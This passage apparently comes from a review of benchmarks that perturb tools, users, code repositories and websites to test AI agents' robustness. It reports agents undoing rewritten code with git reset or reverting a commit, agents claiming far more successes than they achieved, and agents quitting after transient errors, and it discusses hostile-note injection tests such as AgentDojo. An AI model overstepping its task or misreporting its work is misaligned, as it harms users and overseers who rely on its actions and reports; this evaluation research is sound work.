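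Perturbations can also make successful runs more expensive. Providers usually charge by the token, the unit of text that a language model processes. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average in the perturbed runs that succeeded than in the clean ones, and it completed 44% fewer tasks per million tokens. The median barely changed, because most of the increase came from a few runs in which the agent went round in circles. Xu and colleagues measured this for only one model.

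They also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a variant after passing the clean task. In 27 of them, its reasoning contained no hint that any value or conclusion might be wrong. In 13, it used a corrupted value in later steps. They say these 30 runs are all the failures of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with the model's score on APEX-Agents. The score fell by 41 points over as many as 300 perturbed runs, equivalent to about 120 complete failures, yet only ten of the 30 runs come from APEX-Agents. Partial credit may explain some of the gap, if many runs lost marks without counting as failures.

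### AgentNoiseBench and noise that is chosen to hurt

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, differs mainly in that a language model adds the noise while the agent is working. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied logs of people using agents and sorted the problems into user noise and tool noise, with five kinds of each. User noise includes vague or contradictory requests, and tool noise includes failed calls, truncated replies and wrong facts. They added both to τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and to VitaBench, which includes food-delivery tasks, but added only tool noise to question-answering tasks that require searching.

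The noise generator takes a user message or tool reply *x* and returns a noisy version *G*(*x*; θ), where θ is the generator's prompt. Wang and colleagues search for the prompt θ* that satisfies

θ* = arg max over θ of L_deg(A_ref, *G*(*x*; θ)), subject to I_solvable(*G*(*x*; θ)) = 1

Here A_ref is a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, and L_deg measures how much the noise lowers its performance. I_solvable is 1 if the agent can still complete the task. The goal is to find the prompt that lowers performance most without making the task impossible. That prompt is then used unchanged for every model.

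Because of this search, the benchmark falls between ordinary variation and an attack. The kinds of noise come from real logs, but Wang and colleagues optimised the wording to make an agent fail. The fixed prompt also does not give every model the same test, because agents that make different tool calls get different replies, and so different noise.

Across 24 models, with four runs per task, scores fell by 20.8% on average. On τ²-bench, the mean score over all listed model settings is about 0.64 without noise, 0.56 with user noise and 0.42 with tool noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often repair a garbled request from general knowledge but can't work out what a broken tool would have returned. Noise in the middle of a run lowered scores the most for most models. In most scenarios, scores fell more for models in a reasoning mode than for those without it.

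Some of the tool noise may make tasks unsolvable despite the constraint. In one example, a passenger asks how many suitcases she can bring. The true record lists an economy seat and one bag, but the noisy reply lists first class and three bags. An agent that answers "three" has correctly read the only evidence it has. It could have done better only if a second call or another tool would return the true record.

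The detailed results also contain oddities that make it unsafe to compare individual kinds of noise. On the airline tasks, each of the 16 models has exactly the same score with "boundary probing", in which the user pushes at the limits of what is allowed, as on the clean tasks. That is very unlikely if the agents really ran again. In one of the two search datasets, three different models have identical scores in every column. The overall finding that tool noise hurts more than user noise doesn't depend on these entries.

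Other researchers change the simulated customer's manner. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2026) reports that customers with traits such as impatience lowered performance on τ-bench by 4% to 20% on average across frontier models. Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built customers who are uncooperative but still supply all the information the task requires, which makes it harder to attribute failures to a flawed test. Agents did significantly worse with these customers too.

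### ToolRobustBench and combined changes

*ToolRobustBench* uses its own tools and tasks instead of adapting an existing benchmark. It has 40 small tools that run locally and always return the same output for the same arguments. Its 48 seed tasks use 16 of these tools, and each task takes one tool call. In one task, the user wants to get from a hotel to an exhibition by metro and asks for "the way to go, not just the time", so the model has to pick `calculate_route` over the similar `estimate_travel_time`.

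Code makes all the edits, each at a particular stage of the tool call. Interface changes, such as unfamiliar tool names, come before the model selects a tool. Request changes affect how it chooses the tool and fills in the arguments. Output changes corrupt the returned data, and runtime changes affect messages about timeouts and other failures. These four families contain 14 subtypes, each at three strengths. Testing seven models, with a separate clean baseline for each family, gives 7 × (4 × 48 + 14 × 3 × 48) = 15,456 test records.

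The models averaged 0.979 on clean tasks. Under perturbation, the averages were:

| Stage of the edit | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Tool interface | 0.918 |
| User's request | 0.773 |
| Runtime messages | 0.688 |
| Tool output | 0.455 |

The models did worst on the subtype that removes evidence from the returned data, succeeding on only 14.2% of those tests. Some of these tests may have been impossible. A human annotator examined 60 of the altered replies and could at least partly recover the answer from all the light versions, 70% of the medium ones and 35% of the heavy ones. The annotator had less to go on than the models, which could also use the original request, but only one of the 48 heavy tasks was solved by any model. The developers conclude that unrecoverable tasks do not explain the failures, which is fair for the light versions but not for the heavy ones.

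ToolRobustBench is the only one of the three projects to report results for combined changes, which Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues leave to future work. It tests five pairs of subtypes, such as similar tool names together with competing values in the reply. At medium strength, models succeeded on 44.8% of the combined tests, compared with 62.1% when only the more harmful change in each pair was applied. At heavy strength, the figures were 20.0% and 29.2%. ToolRobustBench takes this as evidence of negative interaction between the changes.

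Two changes should cause more failures than one even if they don't interact. The developers' averages imply that models succeeded about 89% of the time under the milder change at medium strength. If the two changes cause failures independently, models should succeed under both about 55% of the time (0.62 × 0.89). The observed 44.8% is lower, so the changes seem to make each other worse. At heavy strength, though, the same calculation gives 21% (0.29 × 0.72), which is almost exactly the observed result. The calculation is rough because it multiplies averages over many models and pairs. The developers also left out pairs on which nearly every model scored zero, and each combination of model, pair and strength has only 16 tests.

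### Edits by rule and edits by language model

Edits made by rules are easier to reproduce than edits written by a language model. Anyone who runs the same code on the same task gets the same variant and can read the code to see what changed. A language model may write a different edit each time, but testers can fix that by saving the edits before any agent runs, as AgentPerturb does. That isn't possible in AgentNoiseBench, where the generator edits replies that don't exist until the agent makes its calls.

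Language models can make a wider range of edits than rules can. A rule can rename a field or reformat a date, but it would struggle to restate a legal memo in the words of a hurried colleague or add believable notes from an unrelated project. ToolRobustBench assembles its tests with code but needed GPT's help to word the templates. Fluent text isn't necessarily realistic, though. AgentPerturb and AgentNoiseBench both ask their models for changes that will cause agents to make mistakes, and neither has data on how often such changes occur in practice. A simple rule that reproduces a real change, such as last month's new date format, may be a more realistic test.

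Rules and language models also make different kinds of mistakes. A rule that writes every date as day/month/year would make 5 June in the airline request readable as 6 May, and would create the same confusion in every task with a day from 1 to 12. Somebody who reads the rule can find the mistake and fix it once for all the tasks. A language model might change "no later than 5 June" to "around 5 June" in one request out of fifty, and nobody will know unless they read that request. A second model can check for such mistakes, but it may miss the same ones.

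Editing structured data with rules and prose with language models gets most of the benefit of both methods. People should still read the model's edits when there are few enough to read them all, as in AgentPerturb, which has 25 × 12 = 300 variants per benchmark.

### Inherited errors and familiar tasks

A perturbed benchmark that reuses the original checker inherits its mistakes, which can shrink the measured drop in success. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks are faulty. Suppose an agent always fails those and succeeds on the 26 sound tasks 80% of the time without perturbation and 60% with it, a drop of 20 percentage points. Over all 50 tasks, its success rate falls from 41.6% to 31.2%, a drop of only 10.4 points. The relative loss is 25% in both cases, which is one argument for reporting it as well. But the relative loss can also be distorted if the agent sometimes passes a faulty task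 by making the same mistake as the answer key. A perturbation could then stop the agent from making the mistake, and the test would count the improvement as a failure.

A checker that is right for the original task can also be wrong for the variant. In one AgentNoiseBench edit, the baggage customer asks in passing whether the airline serves meals on long flights. A checker written for the original request doesn't cover meals, so it can't penalise an agent that ignores the question.

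The other problem is that a model may have seen a public benchmark's tasks or answers in its training data. If it remembers an answer only when it sees the original wording, its score will drop sharply on the perturbed version, and the tester will mistake an inflated clean score for fragility. If it recognises the task despite the edit, its score will drop only slightly and it will look robust. In the acquisition task, a model that had memorised 5,871.6 could give the right answer without having the missing multiple or asking for it. Xu and colleagues don't examine either problem for APEX-Agents or Toolathlon.

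An expected-change relation can expose memorised answers. If the tester changes the company's earnings from $466 million to $512 million throughout the documents, the correct answer becomes 12.6 × 512, or $6,451.2 million. A model that still reports $5,871.6 million has probably memorised the original answer. AgentPerturb can't include this test in its current form because its verifier rejects any edit that changes the answer.

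## Perturbed code repositories and web interfaces

When a tester rewords an office task, a person or a language model has to judge whether it is still the same task. Code allows a stricter check, because the tester can run the program before and after an edit and compare the results. Testers can therefore rewrite large parts of a software project and still have good evidence that the agent faces the same problem.

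### What "same behaviour" means for code

In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, a coding agent gets a real project's code repository and a description of a bug, which it has to fix. The agent succeeds if the repaired code passes two groups of automated tests: fail-to-pass tests, which failed while the bug was present, and pass-to-pass tests, which already passed before the repair.

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, rewrote code repositories that contained a bug, leaving the bug unchanged. They call a rewrite semantics-preserving if, for every possible input, the old and new programs return the same value or raise the same error, have the same side effects, and either both finish or both run forever. Nobody can test every input, so in practice they accept a rewrite if every test in the project's test suite gives the same result before and after it.

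Same behaviour includes the bug. Suppose the airline allows one free date change, but its code contains this mistake:

```python
if changes_made < 0:
    change_for_free(booking)
else:
    charge_fee(booking)
```

The number of changes is never below zero, so every passenger pays. Swapping the two branches gives this:

```python
if not (changes_made < 0):
    charge_fee(booking)
else:
    change_for_free(booking)
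```

Both versions charge Ana Sousa for her first change, and the same repair, replacing 0 with 1, fixes both.

### The 14 transformations

Swapping branches is one of 14 transformations that Mahmud and colleagues wrote for Python code:

| Transformation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Switch if and else | Negates the condition and exchanges the branches |
| Rewrite a for loop | Replaces it with a loop that fetches each item explicitly |
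| Split an "and" condition | Turns `if a and b` into one `if` inside another |
| Swap a comparison | Turns `a < b` into `b > a` |
| Unroll a while loop | Writes out one pass of the loop separately |
| Double a negation | Turns `if a` into `if not not (a)` |
| Reorder operands | Turns `a + b` into `b + a` |
| Rename a local variable | Uses a synonym |
| Split a string | Turns `"timeout"` into `"time" + "out"` |
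| Add a true condition | Puts a block of code under a condition that always holds |
| Add error handling | Catches an error and raises it again |
| Add dead code | Inserts a block that never runs |
| Add a dead string | Stores a phrase from the bug report in a variable that nothing reads |
| Add a dead method | Adds a method that does nothing, with a name from the bug report |

Some of these are tidying that a programmer might do, while others produce code that few people would write. The last two insert decoys. Agents often find the faulty code by searching the repository for words in the bug report, and the decoys add false matches to the results.

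Even simple transformations can change a program's behavior in a large project. `a + b` equals `b + a` for numbers but not for strings, and some programs read the names of their own variables while running, so renaming one changes what they do. The transformation code therefore skips any edit it can't establish is safe.

Mahmud and colleagues validated the transformations by applying each one separately, at every eligible place, to three projects: SymPy (symbolic mathematics), sqlfluff (a style checker for database queries) and xarray (labelled arrays of data). All 42,971 tests in the three test suites gave the same result before and after each of the 14 transformations.

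They did not rerun the tests on the variants they gave to the agents. They argue that a series of steps that each preserve behaviour must preserve it overall. This is sound if each step preserves behaviour in every repository, but the evidence covers only three projects, and the agents also worked on others. Running each variant's own test suite would have closed this gap.

### How the sampler builds a variant

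A program called a sampler makes the variants at random. For each one, it makes these choices:

1. It picks three of the 14 transformations.
2. It picks files for each transformation. It first draws a probability between 0 and 1, then includes each file with that probability, so some variants contain a few edits and others contain edits throughout the repository. Files that the reference repair changes are always included.
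3. It rewrites 70% of the eligible places in each chosen file.
4. If it has picked a decoy transformation, it takes up to five names or phrases from the bug report, which a language model has extracted, and limits how many files receive each decoy.

The sampler always edits the files that need repair, so its variants should be harder than variants with the same amount of rewriting spread evenly over the project. But it does not use the agent's failures to choose edits, so a search guided by failures could find even harder variants.

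The sampler does not change the test files, so the same tests determine whether a repair succeeds in the original and the rewritten code. If the tester rewrote the tests too, a lower score could come from a damaged test.

Decoys were limited because, when a variant contained too many, agents often noticed the strange code and restored the repository to its earlier state, for instance with `git reset`. They then worked on the original code, so the result did not measure how they handle the rewritten version. Even with these limits, an agent using the model MiniMax M2.5 found in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and undid it. Such runs shrink the measured drop. This behavior would also be alarming in a real company, where the latest commit might be a colleague's work.

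### Two scaffolds, four models, 54 tasks

Mahmud and colleagues used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which people have checked for quality, and 26 from the newer SWE-bench Pro. They ran Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 on both benchmarks in two scaffolds, for a total of 16 configurations. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold gives a single agent only a command line. OpenCode adds tools for searching, editing and browsing, and lets the main agent delegate work to other agents.

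Each agent attempted each task 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants, because a new variant provides more information than a second run on an old one. The total was about 17,000 runs.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Clean success | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 89.1% | 1.3 points | MiniMax, 2.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 points | Qwen, 5.5 |
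| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 76.4% | 1.9 points | Claude Opus, 6.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 points | Kimi, 4.2 |

Success fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, mostly by small amounts, and in six the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero. If rewriting had no effect, fewer than one of the 16 intervals should exclude zero by chance, so the effect is probably real. However, the intervals reflect only the variation between runs on these 54 tasks, so a different selection of tasks could give different drops.

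A different model has the largest drop in each row. Qwen lost the most under OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.2 points under mini-SWE-agent on the same tasks. Robustness therefore seems to depend on the combination of model, scaffold and codebase. The ranking by success rate was much steadier, and rewriting the code barely changed it.

Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that the simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, is more robust. Its average drop is smaller on both benchmarks, but much of the difference comes from individual models. Without Qwen, the average drop on SWE-bench Verified would be about 0.7 points under OpenCode and 1.7 under mini-SWE-agent. The advantage of mini-SWE-agent is clearer on SWE-bench Pro, although Claude Opus lost more with it than with OpenCode.

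Three of the 26 SWE-bench Pro tasks produced about two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop. With 20 runs per condition, the success rate on a single task must change by about 25 points to be distinguishable from chance. Of 432 combinations of task and configuration, 14 had an interval that excluded zero. Some of those were improvements, including one in which an agent's success rate was 55 points higher on the rewritten code.

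The perturbations increased effort more consistently than they increased failures. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the cost rose by between 4.0% and 22.9% in all eight configurations, while the number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%. The cost rose mostly because agents read more text at each step. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose by 8.8% to 12.6% under OpenCode and hardly at all under mini-SWE-agent.

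Logs of individual runs show how harmless code can cause a failure. Claude Opus searched one repository for a keyword from the bug report and was sidetracked by decoy strings. Kimi saw a unit test fail near a string that the sampler had split, blamed the split string, and submitted an incorrect fix without investigating further.

### Renaming and remembered repositories

The transformations above rename only local variables, so an agent still sees familiar files, classes and methods. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes those as well. It rewrites a task at four levels: the wording of the bug report, the names in the project, the order of definitions within files, and the code near the bug.

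A translator between the agent and the repository changes the names the agent sees. For example, Django, a popular web framework, has a class called `QuerySet`, which the agent may see as `LedgerSuite`. When the agent uses the new name in a command, the translator restores the old one before the command runs. The names in the project's real files stay the same.

With all four levels combined, success on SWE-bench Verified fell from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1 and from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. Renaming caused most of the decline, lowering each model's success rate by 6.0 to 7.4 points by itself, while rewording the bug report lowered it by 0 to 2.0 points. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell the furthest, by 14.4 points, but it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs that models had seen them in training.

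Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute the drops to lost familiarity. Before the main experiment, experts gave the models fragments of each bug report without the code. For more than 65% of the tasks, each model produced specific details that were not in the prompt. To test whether the rewriting itself makes tasks harder, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 17.27% of them both with and without the changes, though it used 22% more input tokens on the changed versions.

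This evidence is suggestive but thin, because 17.27% is only 19 tasks. If the model had lost the same proportion of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved about four or five fewer tasks. A new name can also be less informative than the old one. "Ledger" is a poor hint that a class handles database queries, and this would slow down even an agent that had never seen Django. Memorization probably explains some of the drop, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

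### StressWeb's altered websites

Some agents work through the same web pages as people, clicking buttons and filling in forms. For these agents, the tester can leave the task alone and change the page. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, generated ten working websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Each task runs on the clean site and under six perturbations:

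| Condition | How the site changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No change | 53.9% |
| Noise | The page's underlying code gains hidden elements, decoys and broken-up text | 49.8% |
| Chaos | Elements move, rotate or change size | 45.8% |
| Failure | Clicks and text entries fail at random, with probability 0.35 | 46.1% |
| Pop-up | Windows interrupt the task and need handling first | 43.0% |
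| Explicit remapping | Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% |
| Implicit remapping | Those buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26.2% |

The scores are averages over eight models. Bai and colleagues give the clean average as 54.3% in their text, but their scores for the individual models average 53.9%. A score is the share of passed checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or completing a required field, so an agent can earn half the points on a task without finishing it.

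Agents often failed to notice that a click had done nothing useful. Under both kinds of remapping, at least 96% of runs contained the same action twice in a row, and in one run the agent repeated an action 92 times. Most models came close to the 100-step limit on average. Agents also reported far more successes than they achieved, up to 5.3 times as many under remapping.

The clean results also call for some caution because the agents struggled even on unmodified pages. The models took between 49 and 80 steps on the clean sites and passed only about half the checkpoints, while human volunteers completed every task in about seven steps on average.

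### Does a remapped button preserve the task?

Suppose the airline's "Change flight" button now requires a double click. Ana Sousa still wants to fly on 5 June, the flight still has free seats, and the correct final record is the same, so the task is unchanged when judged by its final state.

Remapping a button so that one click no longer activates it changes the meaning of an action, whereas a meaning-preserving perturbation leaves every tool working as defined. Explicit remapping resembles giving a tool a new, correct description, so an agent that ignores the notice has made a mistake. Implicit remapping is closer to an undocumented change in a tool's behaviour. A single click selects the button, which gives a careful agent a clue, but the agent has to experiment to discover the rule.

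The task is also solvable only if the agent can double-click. Bai and colleagues shorten the list of actions in their published prompt, and none of the printed examples is a double click. If an agent has to send two separate clicks with several seconds of computation between them, the page may not register a double click. The human volunteers succeeded on every task, but this doesn't show that every agent's controls allow it.

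Implicit remapping therefore measures how well an agent discovers a new rule, and its 26.2% should be reported separately from the results for noise and layout changes. Websites rarely require a double click on an ordinary button, so the result is probably weak evidence of how agents perform in normal use.

### Adding failures to existing web benchmarks

Building websites gives the tester full control but takes work. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds failures to three existing benchmarks without changing their code. It routes the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program between the browser and the website that can delay or replace a page. To simulate a network error, the proxy delays the page and shows an error message in its place. To simulate a server error, it returns the standard code for a fault on the website's side. In both cases, the agent should refresh the page, as a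 person would.

Each benchmark was tested using GPT-4o, with either its own agent or a leading published one. The test was then repeated with an extra instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with instruction | Server error | Server error, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
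| REAL (112 tasks) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

Kara and colleagues also sent the no-fault runs through the proxy and found that the proxy alone did not lower success. On WebArena, agents took about three steps after a network error instead of the usual 12.6, because they declared the task impossible and stopped. The added instruction recovered almost all of the loss on WebVoyager. On WebArena, it recovered about two-fifths of the loss from network errors and half the loss from server errors. On REAL, it recovered about a fifth of the loss from server errors and none of the loss from network errors. Kara and colleagues give the gain for server errors on WebVoyager as 0.25% in their text but 11 points in their table.

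Where the instruction helps, the agent was already able to recover but did not try, and a developer can fix this easily by adding the instruction. Sometimes the scaffold handles recovery instead. For example, WebVoyager's scaffold goes to Google after an error, which may explain why server errors affected it less.

### Varying the look and content of apps

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger, a map and a shop. Their appearance and data come from text files, so a tester can produce thousands of versions by editing colours, fonts or entries. The main experiment used 15 easy tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, and eight variations, four in appearance (such as a dark theme or a hard-to-read font) and four in content (such as long descriptions or German text). It tested seven agents in more than 10,000 runs in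 total.

Kimi-VL's average success rate was 63% on its best version of the apps and 4% on its worst. On the message-sending task, GPT-4o ranged from 42% to 0% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 75% to 20%. The variations affected agents differently. A dark theme hurt UI-TARS, which takes only screenshots as input, and German text helped some models and hurt others.

These ranges compare the best and worst versions, so they overstate the variation that a typical user would meet. They also mix changes such as a different font with changes that are closer to attacks, such as a banner falsely stating that the task is complete. Kimi-VL did worst with German text and with adversarial descriptions, which can include such a banner.

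Ullrich and colleagues also compare the standard deviation of success within one version of the apps with the deviation across all versions. For three agents, the deviation across versions is more than twice as large. Pooling runs from several versions can't give a smaller deviation than the average within a version, so some increase is expected from arithmetic alone, and only its size is evidence of sensitivity.

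### What each check guarantees

For code, the same kind of test checks both that a rewrite preserved the program and that the agent's repair works. Chen, Yang and colleagues use this approach most directly. Before giving an agent a variant with reordered or rewritten code, they require the pass-to-pass tests to pass and the fail-to-pass tests to fail, so they know the rewrite has not fixed the bug by accident. A gap in the tests weakens both checks. If no test covers refunds, a rewrite or repair that breaks refunds looks safe.

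Even a complete test suite checks only the finished code. *SWE-Shift* (2026) changes a coding agent's workspace partway through a task and compares two continuations from the same saved point, one with the change and one without. Its success criteria include whether the agent preserved valid work and recovered properly. Across 17 agent systems, these criteria revealed recurring failures that the original tests can miss.

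Perturbed code can be checked by running the program before and after the change, but interfaces have no equivalent test. Software can confirm that a calendar with a dark theme stores the same events, but not that a user can still read them. Bai and colleagues rely on human volunteers for this, while *OpenApps* has no separate step to validate its tasks, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out in its review of such benchmarks.

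OpenApps judges runs more strictly. It compares the complete state of the apps with the target state, so an agent that adds "buy milk" but also deletes a calendar entry fails. StressWeb's checkpoints show how far an agent got, which helps to locate a failure, but they check the page for expected conditions and could miss an unwanted change elsewhere. WAREX uses each benchmark's own checker, which for REAL and WebVoyager is a language model's judgement. WebVoyager's tasks also run on live websites, where a page can change between the clean run and the faulty one.

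## Checking that a changed test is still the same task and still solvable

Office tasks and customer requests don't come with a test suite the way a code repository does, so the tester has to specify what makes two versions the same task. Shahriyar and colleagues do this with what they call an executable task contract, which states their four conditions for a valid variant as formulas that a program can check.

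### The four checks

Let *z* be the original test, made up of the request, the initial state and the tools, and let *z*′ be the variant. The tester writes a contract *C* for *z* before any agent runs. For the airline task, it could contain these parts:

- Protected facts (*P*): the reservation number, the route, the cabin and the date the passenger asks for.
- Protected relations (*R*): K7Q2 belongs to Ana Sousa.
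- Authorised outcome (*Q*): K7Q2 is confirmed on 5 June, and no other reservation has changed.
- Permitted edits: the tester may reword the request and add reservations for other passengers.
- Accepted plans (Π): any series of tool calls that changes the date with `change_reservation`.

A variant is valid if it passes all four checks (∧ means "and"):

Valid_C(*z* → *z*′) = K(*z*, *z*′) ∧ L_C(*z*, *z*′) ∧ SameTask_C(*z*, *z*′) ∧ F_C(*z*, *z*′)

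K requires the variant to be well formed, and L_C requires the contract to permit the edit. The other two checks are:

SameTask_C(*z*, *z*′) ⇔ P_C(*z*′) = P_C(*z*) ∧ R_C(*z*′) = R_C(*z*) ∧ Q_C(*z*′) ≡ Q_C(*z*)

F_C(*z*, *z*′) ⇔ there is a plan π in Π_C such that Exec(*z*′, π) ⊨ Q_C(*z*)

≡ means both definitions of success accept the same outcomes. Exec(*z*′, π) is the result of carrying out plan π on the variant, and ⊨ means this result satisfies the condition to the right of the symbol. That condition is the outcome required by the original task, Q_C(*z*), so an edit that loosens the variant's own definition of success can't make an impossible task look feasible.

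Each bad variant below fails exactly one check, though in practice many fail several.

| Variant of the airline test | Failed check |
|---|---|
| The passenger writes "Could you put me on the 5 June flight instead?" | None |
| An added reservation has no passenger name, which the database requires | Well formed (K) |
| The tester rewords the airline's rules without changing their meaning | Permitted edit (L_C) |
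| The passenger asks for 6 June | Same task (SameTask_C) |
| The added reservations fill every flight on 5 June | Feasible (F_C) |

The third variant is harmless, and another contract could permit it, but a study of how agents handle reworded requests shouldn't include variants that also reword the rules.

A contract can only enforce what somebody has written into it. Shahriyar and colleagues judged the same 192 variants by three specifications. The first accepted only the main way of doing each task and admitted 64 variants. The second also accepted a backup route, such as cancelling and rebooking for the airline, and admitted 80. The third ignored the recipient of the payment or report and admitted 128, including 48 in which the recipient had changed or an extra one had become acceptable. The researchers left the recipient out on purpose, but a tester could easily forget a fact. They also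 acknowledge that contracts suit structured tasks, where somebody can list the facts that matter, better than open-ended ones.

### Similar text and the same task

Many testers skip this check and accept any edit that stays close to the original text. They use an embedding model to turn both texts into vectors and set a threshold on the distance between them. This requires no knowledge of the task, so testers can apply the same rule to a whole benchmark.

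Shahriyar and colleagues tested the idea on 64 tasks in email, payments, calendars and access control, each with a record that included a free-text note. For every task they made 13 harmless edits, 10 hostile notes that asked the agent to do something the user didn't want, and 2 edits that changed the task itself, such as swapping the payee on an invoice. They set each threshold so that 95% of the harmless edits on a separate group of tasks fell within it.

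| Embedding model | Harmless edits admitted | Valid hostile notes admitted | Task-changing edits admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 804 of 832 | 450 of 640 | 128 of 128 |
| E5 | 800 of 832 | 352 of 640 | 96 of 128 |
| BGE | 813 of 832 | 484 of 640 | 127 of 128 |
| MPNet | 792 of 832 | 350 of 640 | 112 of 128 |

The distance thresholds admitted 75–100% of the edits that changed the task and rejected 24–45% of the valid hostile notes. In the airline test, changing "5 June" to "6 June" replaces one character, while a remark about a sister's wedding adds a whole sentence, so a distance measure will often treat the remark as the bigger change. Tightening the threshold doesn't solve the problem. With MiniLM, a stricter threshold rejected all 640 valid notes and still admitted 32 of the 128 task-changing edits.

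These mistakes can distort a robustness score. The researchers ran four small open models on every variant and stored the runs so they could score them under different rules. With a MiniLM threshold, Mistral-7B appeared vulnerable on all 64 tasks. When they also applied the contract, only 26 tasks still had a successful attack. On the other 38, every success came from an edit that had changed the task. An agent that pays payee B because the invoice now names payee B has arguably done its job, but the threshold rule counted the payment as a successful attack.

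The figure of 26 for Mistral is probably too low, because the threshold had also thrown out more than half of the valid notes. Under the contract alone, 48 of the 64 tasks had a successful attack. So the threshold alone overstated Mistral's weakness by 16 tasks, and using both missed 22 tasks with real successes.

The percentages show that a threshold can't be relied on to protect a fact such as a payee or a date. They don't measure how often a threshold would be wrong on ordinary edits, because the experiment takes the contract's verdict as correct and its task-changing edits are deliberate traps.

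An entailment test checks meaning more directly by having a language model judge whether one text logically implies another. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, used such a test on school maths problems, requiring the changed problem to imply the original. Golsefid also checked that the numbers were preserved and had a model judge whether the meaning was the same. Of 5,673 candidate variants, 4,473 passed these checks.

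Entailment in this direction catches lost information but can miss additions. For example, "Move my flight to 5 June and cancel my brother's" implies "Move my flight to 5 June". This check can also miss a narrower request. If the passenger originally wrote "no later than 5 June", the variant "on 5 June" implies the original but no longer allows the agent to pick 4 June. Requiring entailment in both directions would catch both errors, but it would also reject every variant that adds irrelevant sentences, as two of the four groups of variants that Golsefid checks for entailment do. Even a perfect entailment test covers only the text, so it would pass a faithful paraphrase of a request that can't be fulfilled because the flight is full.

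### Solving the variant

A tester can show that a variant is solvable by solving it. The easiest way is reference replay, running the original task's saved solution on the variant. For the airline test, that solution would be a call to `change_reservation` with K7Q2 and 5 June.

Shahriyar and colleagues checked the results of replay against the correct answers on 16 small workflows, each with a main route and an approved backup. The workflows were simple enough for a program to try every accepted plan. Six versions of each workflow gave 96 cases, of which 64 were valid. Replay failed on 32 of the valid cases because the main route was disabled or renamed, although the backup still worked. It succeeded on 16 invalid cases in which the variant's own definition of success accepted an extra recipient.

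In agent testing, replay failures on valid variants matter most. If a tester renames `change_reservation` to `modify_booking`, the saved call fails, even though an agent can read the new name in the tool list. Discarding every variant on which replay fails would therefore eliminate all tests of renamed tools. A successful replay does prove that one accepted plan still works, if the tester checks the result against the original outcome.

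Sometimes a failed replay does reveal a changed task. AgentDojo, a benchmark for hostile text in workplace tools, marks the places where testers may insert text. In its Slack tasks, one of those places is also a channel identifier. When Shahriyar and colleagues inserted text there too, replay failed in 40 of 132 cases because the saved calls no longer addressed the original channel. A tester needs the contract to tell such a change from a harmless renaming.

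AgentDojo also showed that an agent may never see the changed part of a test. Of 2,592 runs with hostile text in the environment, only 1,089 displayed that text to the agent, so the other runs are not evidence that the agent can resist it. Likewise, an agent that never calls `search_flights` hasn't been tested on a new date format in the flight list. The log of tool replies shows whether the agent saw the change.

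Unlike a saved solution, a reference agent can find a new way to complete a task. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes using a reference agent for newly generated tool-use tasks.

In *A Matter of TASTE*, a verifier agent attempts each basic task with incomplete, out-of-order hints about the solution. It can't simply copy the answer from these hints, so its success is evidence that the task is solvable. The pipeline then makes the basic tasks harder while keeping the correct sequence of tool calls. In theory, the same calls still solve the harder task, but the new request could omit information the agent needs to work them out, so any task edited after the check needs to be checked again.

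If the reference agent fails, the variant may be impossible or the agent may be too weak to solve it. Keeping only the variants it solves also biases the test towards its strengths, so it shouldn't be one of the agents under test. Proving that no solution exists takes an exhaustive search, which is practical only for small environments. For simulated worlds, the testing tool AIProbe uses a planner that looks for a solution independently of the agent under test.

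### Faults that hide the truth

Suppose `change_reservation` replies "success" but leaves reservation K7Q2 on 3 June, and a second call would move it to 5 June. The variant passes the feasibility check because a plan that calls `change_reservation` twice works. But an agent has no reason to call twice unless it can discover that the first call did nothing. If `get_reservation` also wrongly returned 5 June, even a careful agent would tell Ana Sousa that her flight had moved, and the agent would fail the test for believing the only evidence it had.

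He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, therefore admit a fault only if the agent could see evidence against the false value before using it. Let *h* be the run up to the moment the agent receives the false reply, and let ρ be a possible continuation. T_E is the step by which the agent has seen valid contrary evidence, and T_S is the first step after the fault that depends on the affected fact, rightly or wrongly. The requirement is that there is a ρ such that

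T_E(*h*‖ρ) < T_S(*h*‖ρ) < ∞

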